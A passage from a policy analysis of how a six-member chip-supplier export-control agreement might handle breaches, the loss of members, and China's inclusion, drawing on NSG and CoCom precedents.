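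A combination seems safest. Release would require a finding by four of the other five members, apply only to the same kind of goods and the same buyer, carry a shared limit, and end after a year. This would be slower than automatic release, so it would deter less than the model implies, but it would stop a member from declaring a breach simply because it wanted to sell.

### The cost of losing a member, and whether to include China

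The NSG could lose most of its 48 members without losing a reactor supplier. A group of six chip suppliers could not easily lose any of its members, because each makes something the others find hard to replace. In such a group, rules that drive a member out would do more damage than most breaches.

| Choice | Who might leave or refuse to join | What the group would lose |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom-style veto on exports | The United States, and allies that fear American vetoes | Probably the agreement itself |
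| Majority voting on new controls | The maker of the controlled item | Control of that item |
| Exemption by schedule only | A supplier with large open-ended deals | Notice of its future sales |
| Finding without the accused | A member that expects to be accused | Its refusals and what it knows about buyers |
| Wide automatic release | Members with the strongest security worries | The governments most likely to refuse sales |

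These are guesses about how governments would behave, and the NSG record gives them only limited support, since Russia never acted on its hint that it might leave. One way to discourage members from leaving is to attach a benefit to membership. The American licence exception already does this on a small scale. In 2022 the United States did it on a larger scale by exempting 37 countries from its new rules on foreign-made goods bound for Russia because they promised similar controls. Neither benefit would restrain the United States, because it grants them.

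China is the hardest case. It has the legal means to take part, and it belongs to the NSG, though not to Wassenaar. According to CSIS, China has passed at least five laws since 2020 that strengthen its economic security powers, and it can now block named buyers and control goods made abroad, which most American allies cannot. But an agreement meant to limit China's computing power can't have China as a full member, because China would see other governments' suspicions about Chinese firms and, under consensus, could veto every control aimed at them.

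Leaving China out also has drawbacks. Chinese firms could sell chips to buyers the six had refused, without having to consult anyone, and Beijing could punish members one at a time. When the Netherlands moved closer to the American controls, the Chinese ambassador warned that "China won't just swallow this". None of the voting or breach rules covers whether the others would help a member that suffered retaliation, and a group targeting China would have to decide that in advance.

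How much harm it does to leave China out depends on how much China can export. For now its factories make too few advanced chips even for Chinese companies, so few refused buyers could place a large order there. If Chinese output grows enough to supply data centres abroad, the six will be like nuclear suppliers facing an outside seller, and refusing sales will mostly lose them business.

A separate, narrower agreement with China might then be worth more than one that excludes it. It could cover buyers that both sides have reason to fear, such as terrorist groups, and require each government to tell the other when it refuses to allow a sale to one. It would need no shared list of Chinese companies and no vote on controls against China. CoCom offers a small precedent for adjusting rules as a relationship changes. In 1985, while China was still a restricted destination, the members approved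 faster handling of exception requests for it, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls*. The six could write a review date into their agreement, tied to the volume of Chinese chip exports, so that they would not have to reopen the question during a dispute.
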